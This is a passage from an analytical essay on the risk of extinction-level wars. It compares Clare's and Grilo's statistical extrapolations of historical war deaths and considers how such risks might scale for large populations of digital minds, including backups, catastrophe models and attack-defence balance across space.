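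Distance would make that wait longer. Sandberg notes that a missile fired at Mars would take a few months to arrive, giving its targets time to move. To minds running a thousand times faster than humans, three months would feel like 250 years. Hanson thinks that even crossing a city would seem very slow to such minds, which would greatly discourage space travel. The wars that sped up most would therefore be local or fought with software. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are, so malicious code could arrive in what felt to these minds like two to fifteen days. It could also strike many sites at once, whereas a fast war between neighbouring cities might leave the rest of the population unharmed.

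## How likely the largest wars are: the dispute over past war deaths

The chance that a single war kills everyone is harder to estimate than how often wars start, because no war has come close. By Clare's figures, the Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3% of the world's population, so researchers have to extrapolate from much smaller wars. Clare and Grilo both did this with the same records of past wars, but Clare's estimate of the annual risk is about two billion times Grilo's. Both estimates are for human extinction, which is the same as total extinction as long as no digital minds exist.

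### The records

The data come from the Correlates of War, a collection of databases on conflict since 1816. Its list of wars between states includes only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) counts 95 that began between 1823 and 2003. A new war started every 1.91 years on average, and 79% ended within two years. The median war killed 7,900 combatants, while the Second World War killed 16,634,907, more than 2,000 times as many.

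Counts of battle deaths leave out most civilian deaths. A reader of Clare's essay pointed out that the records also miss much of the early nineteenth-century world. Before 1920, a country counts as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France. Only 23 states qualified in 1816, nearly all of them European. Another database with looser rules counts about 135. The records begin just after the Napoleonic Wars, in one of the most peaceful periods Europe had known.

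### Extending the curve

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law, a distribution in which multiplying the size of an event by a fixed factor always divides its probability by the same factor. Clauset tested this claim with modern methods and found that it holds for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. From his fit, the chance that a new war kills at least x combatants is

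(51/95) × (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in size divides the chance of a war at least that large by about 3.4. This slow decline produces long runs of small wars interrupted by gigantic ones. Clauset compares it to a country where heights follow a power law but have the same average as Americans' heights today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

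The formula can be applied to death tolls larger than that of any war on record. With x at 8 billion, it gives 0.00033, or about one war in 3,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller got nearly the same answer from his own fit in *Only the Dead*. As Clare cites him, one war in 200 would be at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and 3 in 10,000 would kill 8 billion combatants.

Small errors in the exponent greatly change the estimated chance of the largest wars. Clauset gives the exponent an uncertainty of 0.07 either way, which is enough to move the chance of 8 billion deaths from about one war in 8,000 to one in 1,100. Clare and Rani Martin reviewed seven works that fitted power laws to war deaths and found exponents between 0.35 and 0.74 (on the scale used here). The chance that a war at least as large as the Second World War would reach 8 billion deaths is about one in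 nine with the lowest exponent and one in 97 with the highest. Only two of the seven works had checked whether other curves fitted as well, and both found that some did.

For wars closer to those on record, the power law gives more believable results. Clauset puts the chance of another war as large as the Second World War at 43% per century. Grilo quotes another of his results, an even chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years. (The formula above gives about 1,320.)

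### Clare's 1%

Clare divided his confidence between two hypotheses. Under "constant risk", the world still has about two wars between great powers per century, as it did before 1945. The chance of no such war between 1945 and 2022 would then have been 0.98^77, or 21%. Under "durable peace", nuclear weapons, trade and other changes have made these wars 80% less likely to start, which raises that chance to about 73%. Clare would have given constant risk a probability of 65% if he had not known about those 77 years of peace. Given them, he put it at 35% and durable peace at 65%.

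To estimate the chance that a war kills everyone, he then doubled Braumoeller's 3 in 10,000 to allow for civilian deaths. He halved the result under durable peace because he thought wars might also have become less likely to escalate.

| Hypothesis | Clare's confidence | Wars per year | Chance that a war kills everyone | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 35% | 1 in 2 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
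| Durable peace | 65% | 1 in 10 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Weighted average | | | | 0.0124% |

Over the 77 years to 2100 this comes to 0.95%, which Clare rounds to 1%. Grilo correctly derives an annual risk of 0.0124% from Clare's total, but his summary of the inputs contains a slip. It gives one war every five years under durable peace, but an 80% reduction from one war every two years is one every ten. The rate of one every ten reproduces both Clare's total and Grilo's annual figure. With one every five, the risk would be 0.0144% a year, or about 1.1% by 2100.

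Clare wasn't committed to the number. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, which he wrote as poppinfresh (2022), had put the chance of an extinction-level war by 2100 at 0.1% to 1%. In the later essay, he found it hard to see how the Second World War could have kept growing until it killed every farmer in Australia. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety discussed that essay and settled on 0.1%, partly because they expected the power law to stop holding for the largest wars.

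### Has war become rarer?

Researchers disagree about whether the decline in large wars since 1940 reflects a lasting change. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the largest quarter of those on record. One began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He simulated many histories in which the odds of a large war never changed, and 62% of them contained a 64-year stretch with as few large wars as 1940 to 2003. He estimates that the current peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

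The risk may still have fallen. With so few large wars, the test could easily miss a real decline, and Clauset acknowledges that it can only rule out a dramatic one. Using the same data on battle deaths, statisticians at the University of Oslo reached partly different conclusions. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists earlier studies that found possible turning points around 1950 and in 1965, among other dates.

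Part of the disagreement is over whether to divide war deaths by world population. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, repeat Clauset's test with battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, because they want to know a random person's chance of dying in battle. Clauset objects that this assumes everybody contributes equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. World population has grown so fast since 1816 that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline.

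The choice of curve affects the estimated risk of extinction far more than this debate does. Clare's estimate would have been about 2.4 times as high if he had been certain of constant risk, and about a quarter as high if he had been certain of durable peace.

### Grilo's 111 curves

Grilo suspected that a power law overstates the chance of the largest wars, so he tried all 111 types of distribution in a standard software library. For each year from 1816 to 2014, he divided the number of combatants who died from fighting, disease or starvation by the world's population. He kept only the worst tenth of years, in which combatant deaths exceeded 0.0153% of the population, and fitted each distribution to the logarithms of those shares.

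To estimate total deaths from combatant deaths, Grilo assumed that half of all war deaths are civilian, so a year in which combatant deaths reached 50% of the population would kill everyone. For each curve, he took the chance that one of the worst years would be that deadly and multiplied it by 10%, the chance that a given year is among the worst. He then took the median result from the 100 curves that fitted best.

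| Method | Annual probability of extinction | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 100 best fits | 6.36 × 10^−14 | 6 × 10^−12 |
| Mean of the same 100 fits | 0.132% | 12% |
| Power law only | 0.0122% | 1.2% |
| Generalised Pareto only | 0 | 0 |

The power law gives almost exactly Clare's annual figure. Grilo prefers the median, which is about one extinction every 16 trillion years. Even if combatants were just 10% of the dead, the median would rise only to 9 × 10^−10 a year.

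### Why curves that fit the same wars disagree

In the worst year on record, combatant deaths came to 0.15% of the world's population. Grilo's threshold for extinction is 333 times as high. No recorded year falls between the two, so each estimate of the chance of extinction depends on how its curve extends beyond the data.

The generalised Pareto distribution shows how much difference this can make. For values above some threshold, the chance of exceeding it by at least y is

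(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the curve eventually behaves like a power law and has no upper limit. If ξ is negative, the probability falls to exactly zero when y reaches σ/|ξ|. Take σ = 1. At y = 0.5, the chance is 64% with ξ = 0.5 and 56% with ξ = −0.5, which nobody could tell apart with a handful of observations. At y = 100, it is about 0.04% with the positive value and zero with the negative one. Grilo's best fit had a limit below the level of extinction, so the annual probability came out as zero.

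He has two arguments for curves that fall quickly. One is that a power law must fail somewhere, because it implies that a war that has killed 8 billion people is as likely to reach 80 billion as a war that has killed 800 million is to reach 8 billion, and only 8 billion people exist. This exposes a problem with Clare's method. With Clauset's exponent, about 30% of the probability that the method counts as extinction comes from wars that kill more than 80 billion people. But the size of the population only shows that a war can't kill more than 100% of people, which doesn't support a curve that stops below 100%.

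Other limits might apply earlier. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky proposed in 2004 that huge wars become too complicated to manage, and that public pressure on governments to stop grows as more people are drawn in. Clare and Martin found neither explanation fully convincing and saw no technological reason why a modern war would have to stop short of extinction.

Grilo's other argument comes from extreme value theory, which predicts that, under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution (the part covering the rarest and largest events) will approach a generalised Pareto distribution. Clauset, who commented on a draft, replied that this holds only in the limit of infinitely many wars, and that nobody knows how close 200 years of data are to that limit. Grilo also notes that he fitted his curves to the logarithms of the shares killed, which don't have to follow a generalised Pareto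 distribution even if the shares themselves do.

Clauset also criticised Grilo's use of R², the usual measure of fit, which is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. Clauset warned that a high R² is a poor guide when a few huge events dominate. Of Grilo's 111 curves, 102 had an R² of at least 99.7%, yet the annual probabilities of extinction ran from zero to 2.95%. A likely reason is that many curves with several adjustable values can pass close to the few bars in the histogram Grilo fitted them to. He set the number of bars at the square root of the number of data points. The worst tenth of 199 years is about 20 years, which would give four or five bars.

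Clauset would instead have tested which distributions were statistically plausible and refitted only those to many random resamples of the data. Grilo agreed that better methods would help, but said he had no reason to favour particular distributions in the meantime.

### Mean or median

The choice between the mean and the median changes Grilo's result by a factor of about 20 billion. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for something close to the mean. If ten models of the tail are possible, and the data barely help to choose between them, each should keep a weight of about 10%. The overall probability is then the average of the ten models' probabilities, even if nearly all of that average comes from one model.

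Grilo replied that a few extreme models can outweigh all the others in a mean. In his results, 33 curves gave practically no risk, and adding a 34th that gave 0.0219% a year raised the mean to about 0.0006%. He thought a single curve shouldn't have that much influence. He also pointed out that the median of many forecasts had been more accurate than the mean on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Greenblatt has the better argument. When forecasters answer the same question, each has some information and makes some mistakes. Extreme answers are often mistakes, and taking the median limits their effect. Grilo's curves, however, are rival hypotheses, of which at most one is true. Suppose that nine hypotheses give no risk of extinction and a tenth gives 1% a year, and that all ten are equally likely. The annual risk is 0.1%, but the median is zero. Someone who accepted 6.36 × 10^−14 as the overall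 probability could give the power law a weight of no more than about one in two billion, since a larger weight would alone push the risk above that figure. Twenty bad years seem too few to justify so much confidence that the power law is wrong.

Grilo conceded that in a sense he agreed in theory, and said that a weighted mean could be reasonable. The dispute is then over the weights, and here Grilo's case is stronger. He calculated that if the annual risk were as high as the power law implies, a war that killed 10% of humanity in a year would have at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone, which he thought far too high. Clare found this framing persuasive and suggested that his own estimate might be about ten times too high. Giving the power law a 10% weight, and assuming no risk from the other curves, produces a similar result of 0.00122% a year, or about 0.1% per century. That also matches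 the Samotsvety forecast.

The equal-weighted mean of 0.132% a year isn't credible either. It implies a 12% chance of extinction by war per century. Grilo found that a few curves gave more than 1% a year, and nobody in the exchange defended those curves on their merits.

Grilo called the median a prior, a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence, and said it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He later estimated the risk from nuclear war by a different method and got 5.5 × 10^−10 a year.

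### Weapons that past wars lacked

Clare doubted that wars since 1816 all come from one distribution. About a third of them took place before 1900, when no country could have fought across four continents. He thought the Second World War was so large because of new weapons and global connections as well as bad luck. Writing as poppinfresh, he cited the historian Ian Morris, who guesses that the West's capacity to make war rose about fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000.

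In reply, Grilo pointed out that the share of the world's population killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over the past 600 years, although weapons have improved enormously. Defences improve too, and stronger weapons may deter attacks. He added that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962.

The long record is a fair reason not to assume that deadlier weapons mean deadlier wars. The fall since 1962 is less reassuring, because most of the wars in the data happened before anyone had nuclear weapons, and even a tenth of the peak arsenal is far more destructive than anything used in them. A reader made a similar point about asteroids. Curves fitted to the last 200 years of asteroid deaths would show practically no chance of an impact that killed a billion people, because no large asteroid hit in those years. Grilo answered that wars in that time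 have come much closer to causing extinction than asteroids have, so the extrapolation is shorter. He is right, but a new weapon could still change the likelihood of wars between the largest on record and extinction.

### The last year of a war is not a fresh draw

Clare also objected to using years as the unit. Big wars last several years, so a year with many war deaths makes another more likely, but Grilo's method treats each year as independent. Grilo replied that fitting a power law to years gives nearly the same risk as fitting it to whole wars. He guessed that other curves would behave similarly, but he hadn't tested them.

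The most recent work on the sizes of wars supports Clare's objection. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars become large. They model each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor. In each further year of fighting, deaths have about a 10% chance of at least roughly doubling and a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. The large wars became large mainly by escalating, and few began with intense fighting or lasted unusually long.

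They also found that civil wars tend to become less deadly once they pass about 500 battle deaths a year, perhaps because rebels run short of recruits or money. Wars between states show no such tendency, so a large one is as likely to grow as to shrink. The evidence for wars between states is thinner, because only 22 of them had suitable yearly data. To reproduce the sizes of these wars since 1823, the team had to start each simulated war 20 times larger than a civil war and, in the version that matched best, let it escalate twice a year, though other adjustments also worked.

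This matters most for the final year of an extinction. The share killed in that year has to be 100%, but if a war had already killed almost everyone, the year might begin with only a few thousand survivors. No year in the data began with so few people.

Suppose the chance of a war that kills 99% of people is one in 10,000 each year, and that such a war has a 1% chance of killing the remaining 80 million the following year. The risk of extinction is then about one in a million a year, even if the chance of killing all 8 billion people in a single year is practically zero. A method that treats years as independent leaves out the possibility that a war kills most people in one year and the rest in the next.

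The dependence could also lower the risk. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours thought Clare had overstated the risk because a war would probably stop once 90% of people were dead. The survivors might be hard to find, and would have more urgent things to do than look for one another. The yearly data can't show whether the survivors would die out.

Clauset said these extrapolations "are fun, but they are not science". He thought they might help people think about the causes of war, but that nobody should believe the numbers for the extreme tail. Grilo replied that a rough calculation was still worth doing. He also argued that any fundamental flaw in his method would probably affect Clare's too, so it would be better to trust neither than to reduce Clare's figure a little. This seems fair, since Clare's 0.0124% has looked more reasonable only because it is closer to what most people expected.

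### What past wars can tell us about digital minds

All 111 curves describe biological humans, who take decades to replace. Grilo's calculations therefore don't directly support his remark that wars might one day kill trillions of digital minds without threatening them all, and Clare's power law isn't direct evidence against it.

For digital minds, deaths as a share of the population would not show how close a war came to causing extinction. Suppose a war destroys a fifth of a population of a trillion digital minds every month, and the survivors copy themselves back to a trillion before the next month's losses. The population would lose 2.4 trillion minds in a year, or 240% of its size, without ever falling below 800 billion. A usable measure would have to record the smallest number of minds and stored copies left at any point in the war.

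Past wars are a better guide to how often digital minds would fight than to how large their wars would be. Clare's reasons for thinking that the risk may not have changed since 1945 include that independent states still compete without a world government to enforce agreements, and that fallible humans still lead them. Digital minds could replace the human leaders without changing the other conditions. In that case, one war every two years among states is a defensible first guess, though a poor one for minds that think a thousand times faster than humans.

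Wars among digital minds might also escalate as human wars do. Clauset and colleagues suggest that wars between states keep growing because governments can conscript soldiers, raise taxes and bring in allies. A digital state could copy its soldiers for as long as it had hardware, so the supply of soldiers, which may limit civil wars among humans, would be less of a limit. This is a reason to expect a heavy tail in the sizes of digital wars, with a few far larger than the rest, but it doesn't show whether the largest would cause extinction.

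Grilo thinks past wars are a strong reason to doubt that a war fought with AI would wipe out humanity. He makes an exception for AI that outcompetes humans. For that case he would look at how species die out, which often happens after the arrival of a new species they haven't adapted to. A war between digital minds might need a similar exception. In the formula c + (1 − c)q^K, past wars offer some guidance on q, the chance that a war destroys any given site, because armies have attacked many cities and most of those cities have survived, but hardly any on c, the chance of a common-cause loss. None of the 95 wars took place between sides whose populations all depended on the same software, and no weapon used in them could have killed everyone at once.

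## How the risk changes with the size of the population

Every war in these records took place in a world of between one and eight billion people. Applying the records to 10^15 digital minds requires an assumption about what stays the same as a population grows. If a war that kills a given number, such as 33 million, remains as likely as it is now, a huge population is much safer than today's. If a war that kills a given share of everyone, such as 1%, remains as likely as it is now, the population's size doesn't protect it.

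### One power law, two answers

Braumoeller's figures show how much depends on this choice. By his fit, one war in 200 causes at least 33 million battle deaths, and 3 in 10,000 cause 8 billion. The larger toll is about 242 times the smaller and about 16.7 times less likely, so the exponent of the power law is

ln(16.7) / ln(242) ≈ 0.512

Suppose first that the number killed keeps this distribution. A war that killed 10^15 minds would be 125,000 times as large as one that killed 8 billion, and its probability would be

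0.0003 × 125,000^(−0.512) ≈ 0.0000007

or about 7 in 10 million per war. A war with 8 billion deaths would still have a probability of 3 in 10,000, but it would kill only 0.0008% of the population.

Now suppose that the distribution of the share of the population killed stays the same. Since 33 million is 0.41% of 8 billion, one war in 200 would kill at least 0.41% of the 10^15 minds, or about 4 trillion. The chance that a war killed all 10^15 would still be 3 in 10,000, about 400 times as high as if the distribution of the number killed stayed the same.

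This calculation is not a forecast, because it extends a disputed curve far beyond any war on record. How much a larger population lowers the risk under a fixed number also depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponents that Clare and Martin collected, which range from 0.35 to 0.74, the risk would fall by a factor of about 60 to 5,900 as the population grew from 8 billion to 10^15.

The number of wars could also grow. If the number killed in a war didn't depend on the size of the population, 10^15 minds would face the same annual risk as today if they fought about 400 times as many wars, or roughly 200 a year instead of one every two years. If the number of wars rose in proportion to the population, the annual risk would be about 300 times today's.

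Whether a war in a larger population would kill the same number or the same share depends on what limits the size of the war. If the limit is the range of a weapon or the number of soldiers one command can direct, a larger population might not change it, and the number killed would stay roughly the same. If armies and arms factories grow with the population, the share killed is more likely to stay the same. Malicious code that copies itself from machine to machine might have neither kind of limit.

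A strictly fixed number cannot be right for small populations. In a world of 10 million people, which is near the top of the usual estimates for when farming began, the same formula would give each war a 0.9% chance of killing everyone. With a war every two years, humanity would have lasted about 220 years on average. People then could not fight across continents, so the largest possible wars must have grown since, though better weapons and transport contributed to that growth along with larger populations.

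The record since 1823 is evidence against the idea that wars kill a fixed share of the population as it grows. World population was about 2.6 times as large on average between 1940 and 2003 as between 1823 and 1939. If the share had stayed fixed, each war in the later period would have been about 60% more likely to pass Clauset's threshold for a large war, so about 11 of the 24 large wars should have started then. Only 5 did, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. But nuclear deterrence or trade could also explain the shortfall, and researchers chose 1940 as the dividing line after seeing the data, which weakens the result.

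### How armies and war deaths grow with population

Comparisons between societies of different sizes cover a much wider range. Oka and colleagues fitted power laws to the size of each society's "war group", meaning everyone involved in its conflicts, and to the resulting deaths. An exponent of 1 means deaths rise in proportion to population, as they would if war killed a fixed share of people, while an exponent of 0 means war kills the same number whatever the population.

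| Relationship | Exponent | 95% interval | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| War group size against population | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 295 societies |
| Deaths against war group size | 1.18 | 1.12 to 1.25 | 430 conflicts |
| Deaths against population, both world wars | 0.82 | 0.61 to 1.03 | 65 national records |
| Deaths against population, smaller American and British conflicts | −0.31 | −1.32 to 0.71 | 47 conflicts |

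The first of these fits gives a war group of about 38 people, or 3.8% of the population, for a society of a thousand, and about 5.5 million, or 0.55%, for a society of a billion. Larger war groups also suffer more deaths for their size, with a tenfold larger group having about fifteen times as many. This surprised the researchers, who had expected support staff in large armies to lower the rate. Their preferred explanation is that wars in large societies destroy the infrastructure on which civilians depend. They cite the Biafran war, in which about 150,000 combatants fought and around a million people died, mostly in the famine and the collapse of public health that followed.

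These two effects almost cancel out. If the war group grows with the 0.86th power of population, and deaths grow with the 1.18th power of the war group, then deaths grow with population to the power of 0.86 × 1.18, or 1.01. The share killed then stays at about 0.3% whether the society has a thousand members or a billion. This calculation is rough because the two fits use different samples, and combining the ends of their intervals gives exponents from 0.87 to 1.16. Even so, it makes the evidence that larger populations are safer look much weaker than the war group's shrinking share of the population suggests.

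Comparing population and deaths directly also leaves it unclear whether larger countries lose a smaller share of their people in war. For the world wars, the best estimate of the exponent is 0.82, which implies that a country with ten times as many people had about 6.6 times as many deaths, so the share who died was about a third lower. But the interval includes 1, so the share may not have been lower. For smaller wars, Oka and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and deaths, probably because deaths depended on how many soldiers a country sent rather than on how many people it had.

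An exponent between 0 and 1 gives a risk between the two earlier answers. Suppose that the typical number killed grows with population to the power z, while the distribution around it keeps its shape. The chance that a war kills all 10^15 minds is then

0.0003 × 125,000^(−0.512(1 − z))

With z = 0.82, the risk is about 1 in 10,000, a third of what it is with a fixed share. The ends of the interval for z give about 0.3 and 3.6 in 10,000. The value of 0.49 reported for casualties in African cities would give about 1 in 70,000. These risks are much closer to the result for a fixed share than to the result for a fixed number, because a power law falls so slowly that even a large reduction in the typical share has a modest effect on the tail.

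### Scale or peace

Pinker cited the fall in the share killed as evidence that states have reduced violence. Oka and colleagues answer that the fall could be an effect of population size. A small society can call up nearly every trained adult in an emergency and send them back to their fields afterwards. A large state has to train, arm, feed and house a standing army, so it can keep only a small share of its people under arms. They also note that researchers observed the small societies during conflicts, while 95 of the modern states in the sample had neither a conflict nor military service. When they compared the small societies only with states that had one or the other, the difference in investment in war was no longer significant.

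Scale would be a more reassuring cause for extinction risk, because a law of scale might still hold in a society of digital minds that lacked courts, trade or democracy, while a benefit that came from those things might disappear. But the reason for this particular law may not apply to digital minds. If large states have proportionally small armies because of logistics, a society of digital minds could have a much larger share of its population in its armies, since copied soldiers need no food or barracks.

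An army's share of the population may also fall less with size than the overall exponent of 0.86 suggests. The exponent for war groups is 0.96 among the 277 states in the sample, and 0.98 among 12,870 yearly records of states since 1816, so a state with ten times the population of another has an army nearly ten times as large. Much of the overall decline comes from the difference between states and only 18 small-scale societies, whose armies are larger relative to their populations. If the exponent of 0.98 held up to a population of 10^15, an army's share of the population would be only about a fifth lower than at 8 billion. With the overall exponent, it would be about four fifths lower.

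Individual societies also fall far from the curve. Oka told Inverse that 20% of North Koreans belong to the country's war group, as an example of how a smaller society can devote more of its people to war. But the fit gives less than 1% for a country of North Korea's size, about 26 million people. A government's choices can evidently affect this share far more than the size of its population does.

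Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt published a similar comparison in Current Anthropology in 2017. According to Scientific American, they compared yearly war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without states, and the countries that fought in the world wars (19 in the first and 22 in the second). Larger human societies lost more people but a smaller share of their members. *Challenging Steven Pinker’s Better Angels View of Human Nature* (Godfrey, 2019) quotes passages of the paper showing that the number of chimpanzees killed in a year had no relation to community size. Chimpanzee raids thus fit the fixed-number assumption, while human wars fall between the two assumptions.

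Falk's explanation is that small communities are more vulnerable. A raid that kills twenty people removes a fifth of a village of a hundred but only a tiny fraction of a city. This is a good reason to expect large communities to survive attacks by outsiders, but a weaker reason to expect digital minds as a whole to survive a war among themselves. Their extinction would include the attackers, and there is no larger population outside the war.

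Pinker also told Scientific American that the death tolls in the study vary wildly between populations, and that deaths in the First World War fell as population rose. Oka and colleagues found that deaths in that war rose with population, with an exponent of 0.62, but they had only 20 countries and their interval runs from 0.14 to 1.15. Samples this small can't support a precise law in either direction.

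A large group can be more likely than a small one to survive heavy losses, even if each of its members is more likely to die. Godfrey suggested that a person would be safer in a nation of 200 million that lost 60% of its people than in a family of ten that lost half, because the nation would have 80 million survivors. Readers of Godfrey's post correctly replied that a 40% chance of surviving is worse for the individual than a 50% chance, whatever the size of the nation. But the nation would be much more likely to continue than the family, which would have only five survivors, and the risk of total extinction depends on the group's chance of continuing.

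### How far outside the data 10^15 lies

The most populous countries today have about 1.4 billion people. A population of 10^15 would be about 700,000 times larger, which is also the ratio between India and a village of 2,000. The societies compared differ in size by roughly the same factor, so applying the comparison to 10^15 minds assumes that the pattern continues over another range just as large. If war deaths grew with population to the power of 0.95 instead of 1, the difference would not be visible between two countries of similar size, but a 700,000-fold increase in population would halve the share killed.

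The power law for the size of wars has to be extrapolated even further. Clauset's fit covers wars with about 7,000 to 16.6 million battle deaths, a range of a little over three powers of ten. A war that killed 10^15 minds would be 60 million times as deadly as the Second World War, the largest war in that range, which adds nearly eight powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the extrapolation is therefore more than twice as long as the range of the data.

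The samples also include no societies of minds that can copy themselves. The data can show that neither a fixed number nor a fixed share holds universally, and that human societies seem to lie closer to a fixed share. But they give little reason to prefer 7 in 10 million to 3 in 10,000 for a population of digital minds.

### Bad luck, bad years and catastrophes

The calculations so far concern a single war, but a population could also die out through a series of wars, none of which killed everyone. Population biologists have studied this possibility for animals. In *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, Lande (1993) calculated how the average time to extinction depends on K, the largest number of individuals (not sites) that the environment can support. In the model, a population starts at K, grows at a steady rate r whenever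 it is below K, and counts as extinct when it falls to one individual.

The mildest danger is individual bad luck in survival and reproduction, which biologists call demographic stochasticity. As in the models that Ovaskainen and Meerson review, the mean time to extinction then grows nearly exponentially. In Lande's model it is in proportion to

e^(aK) / K, where a = 2r/V₁

and V₁ measures how much reproductive success varies between individuals. With r = 0.1 a year and V₁ = 1, a population limited to 50 lasts about 20,000 years on average, and one limited to 100 lasts about 200 million.

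Bad years, or environmental stochasticity, are small or moderate changes in conditions that affect all individuals in a similar way, such as a run of dry summers. They don't average out in a large population, because every animal suffers the same drought. The mean time to extinction then grows only as a power of K,

K^(2r/V − 1)

where V is the variance of the growth rate from year to year. If r and V are equal, doubling K doubles the expected survival time. If r is twice V, doubling K multiplies it by eight.

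A catastrophe is a large shock that suddenly kills much of the population. Lande assumes that catastrophes arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and that a fixed fraction f of the population survives each one. The mean time to extinction again grows as a power of K. Combining Lande's definitions shows that this power, x, is the positive solution of

r x = λ(f^(−x) − 1)

Such a solution exists only if the population grows faster between catastrophes than the catastrophes reduce it, that is, if r is greater than λ ln(1/f). Lande calls the difference, r − λ ln(1/f), the long-run growth rate. If it is negative, the mean time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of K, so a much larger population lasts only a little longer. The same is true when the risk comes from individual bad luck or bad years.

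If long-run growth is positive, either catastrophes or bad years can be the greater danger, and even a population of modest size may last a very long time. Earlier biologists had thought that catastrophes were always more dangerous, but Lande showed that one influential result for catastrophes held only because its model assumed negative long-run growth. For sufficiently large populations, individual bad luck is always less important than catastrophes or bad years.

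War is more like a catastrophe than like bad luck or bad years, because it is sudden and uncommon and can kill a large fraction of a population at once. The formula can therefore be applied to wars. Suppose, for illustration, that digital minds fight one war a year on average and that each war kills 90% of them, so λ = 1 and f = 0.1. The table shows how the mean survival time changes when K rises from 8 billion to 10^15.

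| Doubling time between wars | Power of K (x) | Increase in mean survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.43 | about 19 million times |
| 4 weeks | 1.00 | about 130,000 times |
| 8 weeks | 0.53 | about 500 times |
| 26 weeks | none, growth is negative | about 1.5 times |

How fast the population grows between wars matters more here than its size. Minds that double every four weeks, the rate used earlier for Hanson's em economy, benefit greatly from a larger K. If they take more than about 16 weeks to double, they lose more in an average year than they regain, and a larger K only makes their decline take somewhat longer.

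Larger populations can survive much longer, even though every war in the example kills the same share, because no single war kills everyone. Without regrowth, about ten wars would reduce 8 billion minds to one, and fifteen would reduce 10^15 minds to one. The benefit disappears if one war can kill everybody. With one war a year and a 3 in 10,000 chance that a war destroys the whole population, the average survival time cannot exceed about 3,300 years, however large K is and however fast the minds multiply.

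Wars also differ from the catastrophes in Lande's model, which could raise or lower the risk. Each catastrophe in the model kills the same fraction of the remaining population, but an enemy might hunt down the survivors or, as Koehler expected, stop fighting. Wars may also cluster, because one war can leave grievances or shifts in power that lead to the next. Wilcox and Elderd (2003) complain that general results about catastrophes and animal extinction rest on a simple treatment of catastrophes, and this criticism applies even more strongly to war.

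### When the dead can be restarted

The clearest difference between digital and animal populations is that a digital one could fall to zero running minds and still recover from a backup. In Lande's model, a population is permanently extinct once only one animal remains. Suppose that wars stop every running mind once every thousand years on average, and that each time there is a 99% chance that some machine or person restarts a stored copy. Total extinction would then take 100,000 years on average. Improving the chance of a restart would lengthen that time much more than adding minds that would all stop together.

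Storage could even save a population whose long-run growth is negative. Such a population could lose more minds to war than it replaced, stop running altogether, and start again from its vaults. But the 99% figure would have to hold after a war that stopped every mind, and such a war might well have destroyed the vaults too.

The speed at which digital minds can be copied may also be a misleading value for the growth rate r. In Lande's model, a catastrophe kills animals but leaves their habitat intact, so K stays the same. War among digital minds would destroy the computers and power stations they need to run, so K would fall along with the population. The doubling times in the table should therefore be those of factories and power stations, which might take months or years to double after a war that destroyed most of them.

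## Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage across space

How many power stations and computers survived a war would depend partly on how far they were from the fighting. The attack-defence balance compares the resources needed to destroy a target with those needed to protect it. If distance favours defenders, a war in one star system could leave the next one unharmed, and the minds there could rebuild. Distant settlements would then come close to being independent sites, and each one would lower q^K, the chance that a war destroys all K sites if their fates are independent. If attackers have the advantage regardless of distance, spreading out would help much less. An attacker might also use each captured system as a base for attacking its neighbours, so losing one site would make losing the next more likely.

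### How the balance changes with distance

In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg argued that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Settlements further apart are safer because their inhabitants have time to move out of a missile's way. But as technology improves, a whole solar system may become easy to reach, and Sandberg suggested that hostile powers would then find it hard to share one. Across a galaxy, defenders might again be safer because a war would take so long to set up, though he was very unsure about this.

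Simple arithmetic shows how much distance could help. Defenders cannot see a launch until its light reaches them, so the longest warning they can get is the projectile's travel time minus the light's. For a distance D, a projectile speed v and the speed of light c (a different c from the one that stands for common-cause loss), this is

D/v − D/c

The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. A projectile launched from there at 90% of the speed of light would take about 2.78 million years to arrive, and the light from its launch would take 2.5 million. Defenders could therefore see the launch about 280,000 years before the projectile hit them.

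A laser beam gives no warning, but it cannot change direction after it leaves. The attackers have to aim using light that left the target long ago, and the beam then takes just as long to get there, so their information is out of date by twice the light travel time when the beam arrives.

| Distance | Age of a laser's aiming information on arrival | Longest warning at 90% of light speed | Longest warning at 99% of light speed |
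|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Earth to Mars, when 12.5 light minutes away | 25 minutes | 83 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Across our galaxy (100,000 light years) | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Andromeda to our galaxy | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

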